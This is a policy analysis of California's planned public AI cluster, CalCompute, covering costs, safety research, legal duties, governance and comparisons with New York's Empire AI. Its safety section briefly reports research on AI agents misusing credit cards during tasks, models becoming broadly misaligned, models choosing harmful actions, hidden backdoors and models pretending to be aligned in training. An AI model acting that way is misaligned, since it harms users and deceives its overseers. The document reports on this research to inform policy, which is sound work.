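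Specialist clouds are harder for an owned cluster to undercut. Khandelwal and colleagues put the 2024 price of a machine with four H100s at $130,000, or $32,500 a chip, though a buyer today might pay less. At the specialists' September 2026 rate of $2 an hour, that sum would rent an H100 around the clock for 22 months. At Amazon's or Microsoft's lowest rate, $7, it would last just over six. These break-even points assume that the purchased chip is never idle. If it sits unused half the time, they double to 44 months and about 13, and the owner's running costs delay them further. A public cluster would therefore easily cost less than renting at the big clouds' list prices, but it would cost less than renting from the specialists only if it stayed busy for years.

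It is somewhat difficult to keep the cluster busy and researchers happy at the same time. Demand rises before conference deadlines, and one of the survey's respondents said that waits became much longer then. A cluster large enough for those weeks would be partly idle in others. Cloud credits handle peaks better. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) recommends cloud computing for short bursts of heavy use and for changing needs, though it calls the cloud prohibitively expensive for leading-edge research.

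Defenders of a cluster reply that credits come with restrictions. Trišović and Sivaloganathan found that papers acknowledging credits from a cloud or AI company were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use an open-weight model, while papers acknowledging donated hardware or supercomputer time were 1.1 points more likely. They attribute the difference to credits working only on the company's own platform, whereas a donated GPU can run any model. The result is fragile because it rests on 940 papers with credits, halves after an adjustment for model size, and is not statistically significant among papers with complete data on authors' countries.

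It also concerns credits that companies give away, some of which can be used only for access to a closed model. California could rent GPUs from several providers for researchers, who could run open-weight models on them just as well as on a state-owned machine. The Legislature would probably have to amend SB 53's "fully owned" requirement first.

Another worry is that the cluster will age. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the share held by a cluster that never grew would shrink by a factor of 36 in three years. But old chips stay useful for research much longer than that suggests. In Chen and colleagues' papers, the A100 was still the dominant chip in 2025, five years after its launch, and *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports that universities there still get worthwhile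 work from the V100, the generation before it. Eventually, though, an old chip costs more to run than a new one costs to rent, because it uses more electricity per operation.

Neither approach guarantees that compute reaches the people who lack it. According to Allen and Taufer, about 71 percent of users of the national systems open to American researchers between 2014 and 2023 came from R1 universities, the most research-intensive category, and they used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Applying takes time and skill, and well-staffed labs have more of both. CSET warned that large-scale public compute could widen existing inequalities. Credits have the same weakness, though a cluster with the support staff SB 53 calls for would at least have people to help newcomers.

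### Startups and falling prices

Giving a startup free GPU time means that taxpayers help pay for a private product whose owners keep any profit. Foster compares public compute to the postal service and broadband, which help businesses of every kind, though the post office charges for stamps. CalCompute could charge startups too, but a price that covered its full costs would remove most of the attraction along with the subsidy, since a startup can already rent an H100 elsewhere for $2 an hour. The case for including startups is strongest if they need something in short supply, such as many linked chips for a few weeks, or if the public benefits in return, for example because they publish the models they train.

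Finally, the gap might close without the state if computing became cheap enough. The compute needed for a given task does fall. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that, with well-chosen software settings, replicating a 1-billion-parameter model from 2023 would take 72 GPU-days on four A100s, compared with the 192 its developers had used. But keeping up with the leading companies takes more compute each year. Allen and Taufer report that the compute used to train notable models doubles about every five months, or more than quintuples each year. The price of an operation would have to drop by about 80 percent annually just to hold the cost of training such a model steady.

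Cheaper computing would considerably help labs with small budgets, but not those with no budget. Lower prices would also let the state fund more computing with the same money under a credit scheme, though they would reduce the value of any chips California had already bought. If the state buys a cluster, that is a reason to buy it in stages.

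## Supporting research on AI safety

Senator Wiener has presented CalCompute as a cluster for AI safety research, which studies whether AI systems behave as intended and how to prevent the harm they could cause. SB 53 allows that use but does not require it. A cluster would most help safety researchers who lack chips, but many are short of other things instead.

### What "safe" commits CalCompute to

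The CalCompute section that the California Legislature enacted mentions safety only as one of four qualities the framework should promote in AI. None of the consortium's 14 seats is reserved for a safety specialist, although one could take a seat meant for an expert in technology and AI. The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) sent to the governor would have reserved a seat for an AI safety expert on a different body, a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

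Wiener's description goes further than the statute. In a statement printed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2025 analysis, he described a cluster "that will conduct research into the safe and secure deployment" of large AI models. The wording closely follows the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the bill he had introduced 14 months earlier. Lawmakers deleted that purpose in August 2024, so his statement probably reuses an older description of the project. The committee's staff mentioned only ethical AI development for public benefit in their own summary.

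The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the September floor analysis, repeats Wiener's sentence and also mentions "safety testing". That is a more specific promise than research because it suggests that someone would check AI models on the state's machines, but SB 53 does not assign that task to anyone. The Economic Security Project, one of the bill's sponsors, urged Newsom to sign it in a statement on economicsecurity.us, saying CalCompute would help people build tools for medical research, climate change and disaster response. The statement's passage on the cluster did not mention safety research.

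### How much compute safety studies use

Much safety work consists of evaluating models by giving them tasks and scoring what they do. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) tested AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks, and found that some misused credit cards while booking flights. The 21,730 runs, with nine models on nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. Longer tasks cost more. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that a single run through one benchmark of software problems that include images cost over $2,200 with the most expensive of three leading models.

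Much of the money spent on testing AI models goes to the companies that run them. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at about $800 in fees to these companies. CalCompute would save evaluators money only on open-weight models, because developers of closed models keep the weights private and control where the models run.

Interpretability research studies the computations behind a model's answers, so it needs the model's weights and usually some GPUs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight Google model with 4 billion parameters. A transcoder is an extra network trained to imitate part of a model in a form that is easier to interpret. The jobs listed in the paper add up to roughly 900 to 1,000 hours on H200 chips, a version of the H100 with more memory. The researchers also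 made 50,000 to 80,000 calls to Anthropic's Claude to judge results, and a public cluster could not have supplied those calls.

Other researchers deliberately produce a failure in a small model to learn how it arises. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) studies models that become broadly harmful after further training on a narrow set of bad examples. Each experiment ran on a single A100 or A40 chip, and together they used about 1,000 GPU-hours.

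Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, needed far more compute because they trained models from scratch. They tested whether training on text about misbehaving AI makes a model misbehave. They built versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that differed only in what their training data contained about AI, then gave each version thousands of scenarios with one acceptable action and one harmful one. On the main set of questions, the ordinary version chose the harmful action 45 percent of the time. A version trained with extra documents about well-behaved AI, which made up about 1 percent of its data, did so 9 percent of the time. The difference was similar on questions the extra documents were not written to match. Each model took about 20,000 H100-hours to train, and the work ran on Isambard, a public supercomputer in Britain.

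| Study | Stated compute | Time on 4 chips | Time on 1,000 chips | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* | About 1,000 A100 or A40 hours | 10 days | 1 hour | $2,000 |
| *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* | 900–1,000 H200 hours | 9–10 days | 1 hour | $1,800–$2,000 |
| Tice and colleagues, one model | 20,000 H100 hours | 208 days | 20 hours | $40,000 |
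| Tice and colleagues, three models | 60,000 H100 hours | 625 days | 60 hours | $120,000 |

The times assume the work divides evenly among chips of the type each study used. The price is the lowest that specialist cloud providers charged for an H100 in September 2026.

A public cluster of 1,000 chips could have run all three studies, but two of them didn't need one. A typical academic can use four GPUs, and four suitable ones would have finished either of the cheaper studies in under two weeks. The same four would have needed more than 20 months for the three models that Tice and colleagues trained from the beginning. (Their fourth main model started from an existing one.)

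More compute would also have improved that study. Training involves random choices, so the same recipe gives a slightly different model each time, and Tice and colleagues lacked the compute to repeat their runs and measure the variation. Training all four models twice more would take 160,000 H100-hours, or about a week on the whole cluster. They also chose to train several weak models instead of fewer models capable of more sophisticated misbehaviour, such as pretending to be aligned during training.

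The true totals are probably higher than the published ones. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), whose training jobs used two or three H100s each, says that failed jobs, restarts and preliminary experiments used compute beyond the amount it reports. Estimates made in advance can also be too low for a particular project. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on eight H100s would take 32 days, but one of Tice and colleagues' models, at 20,000 GPU-hours, would take 104 days on eight GPUs.

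One large project can reduce the compute that later ones need. Tice and colleagues released their models and found that adding the documents on well-behaved AI only at the very end of training gave most of the benefit. That last step used 1 billion tokens, compared with 550 billion for the full run. If compute rises in proportion to tokens, another lab could repeat the step on the released model in about 36 H100-hours.

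### Whether compute is the bottleneck

More chips would not give outside researchers access to the most important models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes black-box access, which lets a tester send prompts and read the outputs, from deeper access to a model's internals. It reports that black-box methods have been unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Yet *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most outside evaluators get only black-box access.

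Even that access can be limited. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks, often through a single connection that has usage limits and is shared with other testers. A state cluster would not ease these limits. Axios also reports that larger security tests are becoming too expensive because of the compute they use, so some testers are short of both access and compute.

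SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they approach outside assessment, but it doesn't require them to give anyone their model weights. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring a yearly audit with access to unredacted materials, though an auditor hired by the developer is not the same as an independent researcher with access to a computing cluster.

Researchers can study open-weight models instead, but the results may not carry over to frontier models. Tice and colleagues say their models are well behind the frontier and cannot handle the long tasks a realistic test would need. A larger public cluster would narrow that gap but not close it.

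People with the right skills may be scarcer than chips. The AI researchers in CSET's survey ranked talent above compute, and they cited a lack of data more often than a lack of compute as a reason for rejecting a project. According to an AIhub interview about similar findings, most respondents would put extra funding towards talent first. However, the respondents were AI researchers in general, and they answered before AI agents could do much of the work.

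In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had developed training methods that reduced common failures such as deception and flattery, and that the best of these methods worked better than ideas from experienced researchers. If agents can propose and run experiments, a small team can use far more computing time, and access to compute limits its research more.

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that as AI takes over the technical work, the judgment to make vague worries precise and decide which questions matter will remain scarce. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper, likewise warns against assuming that alignment research will speed up automatically as AI becomes more capable. But research can need both judgment and compute. *Alignment Pretraining*, which Africa co-authored with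 Tice and colleagues, needed a cluster more than any other study discussed here. The team had to come up with the question and then find tens of thousands of GPU-hours to answer it.

Money is more flexible, since a grant can pay for salaries, access to closed models or rented chips. The private group that calls itself CalCompute has asked donors for $10,000 to rent compute for evaluation, replication and safety work. At $2 an hour, that would buy 5,000 H100-hours, which is enough for about five projects the size of the transcoder study, or a quarter of the compute for one of Tice and colleagues' models.

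The safety argument for a cluster is strongest for projects that train several models from scratch or repeat large experiments many times on models whose weights researchers can inspect. Smaller studies can mostly manage with existing machines or a modest grant. Studies of the leading closed models depend on the companies' permission.

### Capabilities research on the same machines

A cluster open to everyone would also help capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful, and might help it more than safety research. The forum post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, because capabilities work has clearer measures of success and relies more on engineering. The forecast took about a week, and its author calls it highly uncertain, but the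 reasoning would apply to anyone using AI agents on a public cluster.

Because 1,000 chips are a tiny fraction of the world's supply, their computing power alone would probably have little effect on the leading companies' pace, but ideas developed on them could have more. Allen and Taufer note that academics with limited resources have often developed ideas that later worked at much larger scale. A better training or safety method discovered on a few dozen state-owned GPUs could spread to every large developer.

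The state could also favour safety projects when it allocates computing time, and there are precedents for reserving a share of resources. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20 percent of the compute it had then secured to aligning superintelligent AI, and a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A fifth of a 1,000-chip cluster, running continuously, would provide 1.75 million chip-hours a year, enough to train 87 models like those of Tice and colleagues.

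Safety research is hard to define. The agent tests that revealed the misuse of credit cards also showed which agents were best at coding, which is useful to companies trying to improve them. *Alignment Pretraining* is easier to classify, because its method slightly lowered the models' scores on general ability tests. Gan points out that a cloud operator can see whether a customer is training a model or just running one, but will find it harder to tell whether the work is for safety or capability.

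Gan also models a leading AI company that divides its compute between capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the scenarios tested, committing to a fixed safety share before anyone knew how safety research would work had little downside, unless the safety work also advanced capabilities. A public cluster has different users and aims, so the result is only suggestive, but it supports reserving cluster time for safety research if reviewers can identify projects with little value for capabilities. To do that, they would have to read proposals closely instead of relying on how applicants label them.

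### Whether the bills' duties would have covered the state

Someone could use a large public cluster to train a dangerous model, and the bills' rules might not have applied to the state or its university in that case.

SB 1047 would have required cluster operators to check what their largest customers meant to train, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down those customers' work. But these duties applied to a "person", which the bill defined with a list of businesses and associations ending in "any other nongovernmental organization". The word "other" implies that everything on the list is nongovernmental, so a state agency running CalCompute would almost certainly have been exempt, unlike a private company with an identical cluster.

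A modest CalCompute of 1,000 chips would have been exempt anyway because of its size. The bill's minimum for a computing cluster was 10^20 operations per second, which equals about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. The definition did not specify a type of arithmetic, but even counting 8-bit operations, the minimum would be about 50,000 H100s.

The University of California is a harder case than a state agency. The state constitution places it under a corporation, the Regents, and SB 1047's list includes corporations. But UC is a public institution, so the bill's reference to nongovernmental organizations probably excluded it. Stanford, a private university, would have been covered if it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Free time on CalCompute would not have kept Stanford under the cost limit, because the bill valued compute at average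 market prices. At $2 per GPU-hour and 40 percent of top speed, 10^26 operations on H100s would cost about $139 million.

SB 53 puts no duties on cluster operators, public or private. Its rules apply to a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 operations. The law does not define "person", and its text alone does not settle whether public universities are covered. One could argue that the Legislature included them when it dropped the limit to nongovernmental bodies. But courts often presume that a general word like "person" excludes the government unless a law indicates otherwise.

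If UC counted as a frontier developer, it would face the strictest rules. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, from any source, and UC's hospitals alone bring in far more than that. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation from UC, even though it is also a state institution. A startup with revenue below the threshold could train the same model on the same chips with lighter duties and no civil penalty. Business groups had raised a related problem with lawmakers, quoting the governor's expert working group, which said that a revenue test tends to catch large companies from other industries that are only exploring AI.

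With 1,000 H100s, training a model from scratch to the threshold would take about eight years, so a university would more likely fine-tune an open-weight model that someone else had trained past the threshold. SB 1047 would have treated the result as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The whole cluster would need about two years and five months to perform that many operations. SB 53 is less clear, because it counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning toward a model's compute. But it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", so a university that did only the fine-tuning would probably not be covered.

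## Who would own, run and share out the cluster

SB 53 does not specify who would own or operate CalCompute, or who could use it. The consortium would make recommendations on these questions, so its membership matters.

### The consortium's 14 seats

| Seats | Who fills them | Who appoints them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Representatives of UC, other public and private research institutions, and national laboratories | Secretary of Government Operations |
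| 4 | Experts in technology and AI | Secretary of Government Operations |
| 3 | Representatives of labour organisations whose workers are affected | Speaker of the Assembly |
| 3 | Ethicists, consumer advocates and other public-interest representatives | Senate Rules Committee |

The secretary runs GovOps and answers to the governor, so the governor's administration would pick eight of the 14 members. The section has no voting rules. If a simple majority can adopt the report, those eight could adopt it even if every labour and public-interest member objected.

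The four academic seats would be filled if UC, the California State University (CSU), a private university such as Stanford and a national laboratory got one each. The community colleges might not qualify, because these seats are for "academic research institutions" and the colleges mainly teach. Startups have no reserved seats, although supporters of the bill have promised them access to the cluster. A startup founder could take one of the expert seats, but so could an employee of a chipmaker or a cloud company.

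The version of SB 1047 that the Legislature sent to Newsom divided the appointments the same way: eight for the secretary and three for the leader of each house. Its rules on whom they could choose were much looser. Members were to come "from among all of the following" five groups, which may have meant at least one from each, but the bill didn't set a number for each group. The fifth group, staff from other state departments and agencies, does not appear in SB 53.

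Labour probably gains the most from the new formula. A secretary planning a cluster at a university would have named several academics anyway, but nobody had a similar reason to name three union representatives, as the Speaker now must. State departments lose influence, since an official from the Department of Technology, which already runs cloud services for other agencies, could join only as a technical expert. Little changes in the Senate, because SB 1047 would have given its appointments to the president pro tempore, who chairs the Rules Committee that now makes them.

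### What "fully owned and hosted" allows

The statute calls for "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform" but doesn't specify who must own it. The word "public" elsewhere in the section doesn't settle this, because people use it loosely. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, includes privately owned facilities and vouchers for commercial computing in its account of public compute. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, quotes a Vanderbilt University paper that uses "public AI" for both infrastructure that is "publicly-provided, -owned and -operated" and utility-style regulation. The first of these is a stricter test of ownership than the Ada Lovelace Institute's.

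The ownership clause in SB 53 almost certainly means that the platform must be publicly owned. The bill requires the consortium to show that any proposed deal with a company complies with this clause, a requirement that would be pointless if a company could own the platform. But the owner could be the state, UC or several public bodies together.

"Hosted" is harder to interpret. The California Department of Technology's *Unmanaged Cloud Services (UCS)* uses it for a service that the department builds and runs on its own premises for other agencies. On that reading, the public owner would also have to house the machines. But in the computer industry, a hosted service is often one that runs on somebody else's machines. Every cloud platform runs somewhere, so under the looser reading the word would add almost nothing, and courts usually try to avoid readings that make a word redundant.

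| Arrangement | Does it fit the clause? |
|---|---|
| Chips on an ordinary lease | Probably not, because the leasing company still owns them |
| Chips bought in instalments | Depends on when ownership passes |
| Publicly owned machines in a rented data centre | Unclear, because of "hosted" |
| Donated chips | Yes, if the gift is outright |
| A contract with a commercial cloud | Not as the main platform, but possibly as an addition |

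A buyer paying in instalments may become the owner on delivery or only after the last payment, depending on the contract. If ownership passed only after the last payment, CalCompute could run for years on chips that belonged to a finance company, and it would be difficult to call the cluster "fully owned".

ExecutiveGov reports that NASA agreed to house UC Berkeley's supercomputer and storage systems at its Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley. If CalCompute made a similar arrangement with a commercial landlord, the landlord would control the building, power and cooling but not the chips. SB 53 probably permits this as long as public staff run the machines, because it requires CalCompute to include a platform and people but not a building. A cautious consortium would still ask the Legislature to clarify this before signing a long lease.

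Donated chips are simpler, unless the donor can take them back or veto certain uses. Donated cloud credits give the state nothing to own.

UC Riverside's *Ursa Major* describes a partnership through which its researchers use workstations and expandable clusters on Google's cloud. That arrangement could not serve as CalCompute's platform, because SB 53 requires an owned one. SB 53 also says CalCompute shall "not be limited to" an owned platform, so the state could perhaps rent extra capacity for busy weeks. But the bill sets no minimum size for the owned part, so one cabinet of publicly owned GPUs beside a far larger commercial contract might satisfy the wording while defeating most of its purpose.

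### Why the University of California, and how firmly

The consortium must make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that CalCompute is established within UC "to the extent possible", but there is no test for what counts as reasonable or possible. A campus might have room for the machines but not enough electricity, or UC might be willing to run the cluster only if the state covered every cost. The consortium would have to decide whether such problems made it impossible to establish the cluster at UC or only expensive. It could also split the project, for instance by putting the machines at UC and leaving decisions about access to a state board.

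The soft wording may reflect the limits of the Legislature's power. Article IX of the California Constitution gives UC's governing board, the Regents, full powers to organise and govern the university, with narrow exceptions. The Legislature can offer UC money on condition that it hosts a cluster, but the Regents can refuse. CSU has no constitutional protection of this kind, so the Legislature could assign it CalCompute by ordinary law. The governor and the Speaker are Regents. The governor also appoints most of the others, but to 12-year terms, which are longer than a governor can serve.

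UC's autonomy could protect the cluster's choice of projects from political interference. But if UC favoured its own researchers, the Legislature would have few ways to respond besides the budget. A UC professor applying for computing time would be a colleague of the people running the cluster, unlike a startup founder or a CSU lecturer, and the statute reserves no share of the time for applicants from outside UC.

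UC has not committed to hosting CalCompute. According to the April *Meeting Minutes* (2026) of UCACC, UC's faculty committee on academic computing, the university's chief information officers were considering three models for high-performance computing: a regional consortium with federal funding, CalCompute, and a project led by UC. A couple of campuses were already involved in CalCompute, though the minutes give no details. The UC-led option may appeal most to the university because it would not have to share control.

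If UC hosts the cluster, SB 53 lets it accept private donations for it. UC already raises a great deal of private money for research, so the permission adds little to its powers. It may matter more as a reason to choose UC, because the bill's CalCompute section doesn't extend it to any other host, and a state agency generally needs the Department of Finance's approval to accept a gift.

### The computing UC already runs

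The strongest practical argument for UC is that its staff already do this work. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC), part of UC San Diego, operated roughly 3,000 GPUs and 250,000 conventional processor cores in 2024, according to the National Research Platform's *Towards a Globally Distributed Open Cyberinfrastructure* (2024). That is about three times as many GPUs as the 1,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, though GPUs of different ages run at different speeds, so the count is a poor measure of overall speed. About two-thirds of the center's computing was outside the federal system for allocating computing time.

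SDSC has experience with both hardware and outside users. It lists several separate machines, including Expanse, Voyager and Cosmos, as well as a shared cluster called Triton. It also houses other organisations' equipment and sells consulting and training to industry partners. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that since September 2026 SDSC has led the operations center for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the federal programme that gives researchers computing time.

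SDSC also helps run the CENIC AI Resource (CENIC AIR), a shared system that resembles a small CalCompute. CENIC is the nonprofit that connects California's schools and universities to a fast research network. In March 2026, CENIC AIR had 1,044 GPUs at more than 20 campuses, including community colleges, according to *How SDSC and CENIC Are Bringing AI Infrastructure to California's Classrooms* (Bruch, 2026). Each campus buys and owns its equipment, while SDSC and CENIC handle operations, security and support for all of them.

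The reason for this split is that one security team can look after many sites, but a campus gains little by buying GPUs jointly, because two cost about twice as much as one. In a talk quoted in CENIC's *Reimagining Supercomputing with the Distributed Bring-Your-Own-Resources Model*, SDSC's director, Frank Würthwein, described the approach as "centralize what gets cheaper with scale". Only 14 of California's more than 400 accredited colleges and universities are in the most research-intensive category, and he argues that few of the others could afford their own security team.

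CENIC reports that an average of 600 GPUs on its system were unallocated at any one time in 2025, which weakens the argument that California's academics are simply short of chips. Many researchers may not know about the system, since the figure comes from a page encouraging them to use it. Some of the GPUs may also be too old or too slow for what researchers want to do, and GPUs spread over 20 campuses can't work together efficiently on one large model. The consortium would need to find out why so many were free before recommending that the state buy more. For researchers who need only a few GPUs, publicity and technical help might do more good than a new cluster.

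CENIC AIR would also be an odd fit for SB 53. Public colleges own much of the hardware, but no single body owns all of it, and people don't usually call machines scattered around the state a cluster. The system also leaves out many of the people CalCompute is supposed to serve, such as those at startups and independent laboratories. CENIC AIR is the Californian part of the National Research Platform, a shared national system that is open to nonprofit higher education institutions, according to Cal Poly Pomona's *Research Computing*.

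### Who would get time, and on what terms

Wiener's office described CalCompute in September 2025 as infrastructure "for startups and researchers", but the statute names neither group as users. It is also unclear who would count as a researcher. EleutherAI, a nonprofit outside any university, built its own models from scratch to study problems such as how to stop a model from giving out bioweapon instructions. It relies on grants and donated cloud services, according to Marketplace. EleutherAI could qualify if eligibility depended on the kind of work, but not if users had to be affiliated with a university.

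Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, give a reason to prefer the second kind of rule. They justify public compute by the public goods it helps produce, such as scientific knowledge that anyone can use, and they count nonprofits and some startups among the producers of those goods. By this argument, a startup building open software would have a better claim to computing time than a university lab developing something it meant to license exclusively.

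**Ranking projects.** One approach is peer review, in which experts read proposals and award the best ones a fixed number of chip-hours. Another is fair share, in which each group gets a target share of the machine and the scheduling software lowers the priority of groups that have recently exceeded it. *FAIR-Compute* (2026) describes British facilities that use each method and finds that the choice depends on which resource is scarce. The facility with light-touch fair shares runs out of storage before processing power.

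Processing power would be CalCompute's scarce resource. A cluster of 1,000 chips provides 8.76 million chip-hours a year. If 400 groups shared that time equally, each would get 21,900 hours, or two and a half chips running all year. If reviewers picked 100 of the groups, each of those would get 87,600 hours. Tice and colleagues used 60,000 hours to train three language models from scratch, so a study like theirs would fit within the larger allocation but would be possible with an equal share only if other groups left time unused. However, the reviewers would turn away 300 groups, probably including many with little experience of writing proposals.

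Counting hours is also a poor way to judge what the state gets for its money. *FAIR-Compute* quotes one facility's director as saying that the number of units in an allocation correlates poorly with the amount of science it produces. A project that needs 500 hours can matter more than one that needs 50,000. The operator would also have to divide the machine between queued jobs and interactive work, in which a researcher writes and tests code in real time. Facilities now usually fix that division in advance, and how to adjust it as demand changes is still unsolved.

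Giving companies free computing time could raise a legal problem, because the California Constitution prohibits gifts of public money or property to private parties. Courts allow spending that serves a public purpose even if a company benefits, so the consortium would want to identify such a purpose. One model is the European Union's supercomputing programme, which admits companies that agree to publish their results. The consortium could also charge companies fees. UC San Francisco already charges its own researchers a subsidised yearly rate for data storage, according to the UCACC minutes, so it would be strange to give venture-backed companies free computing time.

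**Misuse.** SB 53 does not assign responsibility for misuse of CalCompute, such as preparing a cyberattack. The operator could require users to identify themselves, describe their projects and accept suspension for breaking the rules. Checking that users were doing what they had described would be harder. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists how to verify this as an open question for public compute, along with how to allocate compute fairly. A victim could sue the attacker, but suing a public operator would be harder because California's public bodies are generally liable for injuries only where a statute makes them liable. If a company ran the machines under contract, the contract would have to set out each party's responsibilities.

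Users might reasonably want a say in these rules. The economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries, held that the people affected by rules should be able to help change them. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that large public compute programmes in the United States and Europe do not meet this standard, because administrators decide who is eligible and who gets time. The same could easily be true of CalCompute. Academics would help plan it, but nothing in SB 53 gives users a place in whatever body runs it afterwards.

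### Capture by vendors and donors

Capture here means that a public project comes to serve the companies that supply or fund it. A company could have a lot of influence over CalCompute without owning any part of it. Much AI software depends on CUDA, a programming system that works only with Nvidia's chips. If Nvidia donated CalCompute's first thousand GPUs, the cluster could still be "fully owned", but users would write their code for those GPUs, and the state would find it costly to choose another supplier when the chips needed replacing.

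A donation can also leave the recipient with running costs it struggles to pay. CASC (2026), a coalition of academic computing centers, describes a "capital cliff" in which grants pay for new systems but institutions lack the regular income to operate and replace them. The same could happen with donated machines. A donor who then offered to cover the running costs would be negotiating with a university that had few alternatives.

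Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, find that outsourcing public AI to companies is fast but risks entrenching the dominant firms. It can also leave governments with too little expertise to negotiate good contracts. Their example is NAIRR's pilot, which received most of its resources as donations from AI firms and other private bodies. The Economic Security Project, which campaigned for SB 53, co-hosted the conference that led to the paper. The paper's concern about dependence on companies is still reasonable, and it applies to a university as much as to a state agency.

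California already has close ties with likely suppliers. Under an agreement announced by the California Governor's Office (2024), Nvidia was to help provide access to AI hardware, software and cloud computing for education and research. The UCACC minutes mention new hardware at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory as part of a partnership with Nvidia. KQED reported in November 2026 that UC had announced another deal with OpenAI to give students ChatGPT. Companies that already work with UC would have a head start, though none of this is evidence of improper influence, and any large AI project would have to buy from somebody.

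Some people at UC would welcome a larger role for industry. Mandy Terrill, who oversees research computing at UC San Francisco, said when asked about CalCompute at the April meeting that a partnership would benefit a UC effort to build AI infrastructure. She suggested that technology companies could build the system and provide the processors, while UC contributed data and training for models. If the companies kept the hardware, the arrangement would break the ownership rule. If they sold or donated it, the arrangement could comply, but the state would still need to ask what the companies received in return, especially if the deal included UC's data.

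SB 53 contains some protection besides the ownership rule. It requires the consortium to describe proposed deals with companies in detail, and it gives six seats to labour and public-interest members, who have less reason to favour a supplier. But the disclosure rule covers only deals proposed in the report, and the operator could sign others years later, after the consortium had dissolved. A gift to UC might not count as a partnership, contract or licensing agreement, and the section neither caps donations nor requires UC to publish them.

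There is also no conflict-of-interest rule for the consortium's members. SB 1047 barred members of its Board of Frontier Models from holding a financial interest in any company the board regulated, but it did not extend that rule to the CalCompute consortium either. An expert who owned Nvidia shares could therefore help recommend which chips the state should buy, unless California's general ethics laws prevented it. Those laws focus on officials who make government decisions and may not apply to a panel that only gives advice. The state's open-meeting law covers multimember bodies created by statute, so the consortium would probably have to deliberate in public.

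The UC CalCompute Coalition is accepting applications from people who want it to nominate them for any of the panel's four groups of seats, though the statute gives outside organisations no formal role in appointments. The coalition also plans to research, among other questions, how to structure partnerships "without recreating private lock-in", according to CalCompute's fundraising appeal.

The consortium could address much of this in its governance recommendations by proposing that UC publish every gift, that donors have no part in choosing projects, and that the operator refuse hardware it cannot afford to run. The Legislature could then make those rules a condition of the money. It can also control purchasing more directly, because an exception to UC's autonomy lets it set competitive bidding rules for the university. Those rules could stop UC from buying its next chips from a previous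 donor without considering other bids.

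## Public clusters elsewhere: cost, control and use

New York, the US government and Britain have already had to answer many of the questions that SB 53 leaves to the consortium. In a CalMatters commentary, Natalie Foster cited the New York and British programmes as signs of momentum and imagined a California network that would serve entrepreneurs as well as researchers. Of those two programmes, only Britain's gives startups computing time, though New York's is the closer model for another state.

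### New York's Empire AI

New York Governor Kathy Hochul announced Empire AI in January 2024 as a $400 million (approximately) computing centre for the state's universities to share. The state put in a $250 million capital grant and promised the State University of New York (SUNY) $25 million over ten years, according to *Hochul launches Empire AI initiative to drive groundbreaking research in New York* (2024). Member universities and private donors were to supply the rest. A year later Hochul proposed another $90 million in state capital, alongside $50 million from new members, according to Rochester Beacon's *UR, RIT join artificial intelligence consortium* (2025). The total now exceeds $500 million, of which up to $340 million is state capital, the Central New York Business Journal reports.

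The first machine, Alpha, opened in October 2024, only nine months after the announcement. The Simons Foundation, a philanthropy that funds science, donated the hardware, and the University at Buffalo already had a building for it. Columbia University's *Empire AI*, a guide for its researchers, lists 192 GPUs in Alpha after an expansion in 2025 (144 H100s and 48 H200s). The second machine, Beta, has 288 B200s. It became fully operational on August 5, 2026, according to Governor Hochul's office (*Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online*, 2026), about 19 months after the contract was awarded in January 2025. Together the 480 GPUs can do about as much arithmetic as 840 H100s, so New York's working system is a little smaller than the 1,000-chip cluster used as an example in earlier sections.

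The permanent building has been much slower. When Empire AI announced the purchase of Beta, it expected to finish the building in 2026, but officials did not break ground until November 2026. The University at Buffalo's *Breaking ground on Empire AI's permanent home* (2026) gives late summer 2028 as the opening date for the third machine, Gamma, more than four and a half years after Hochul's announcement.

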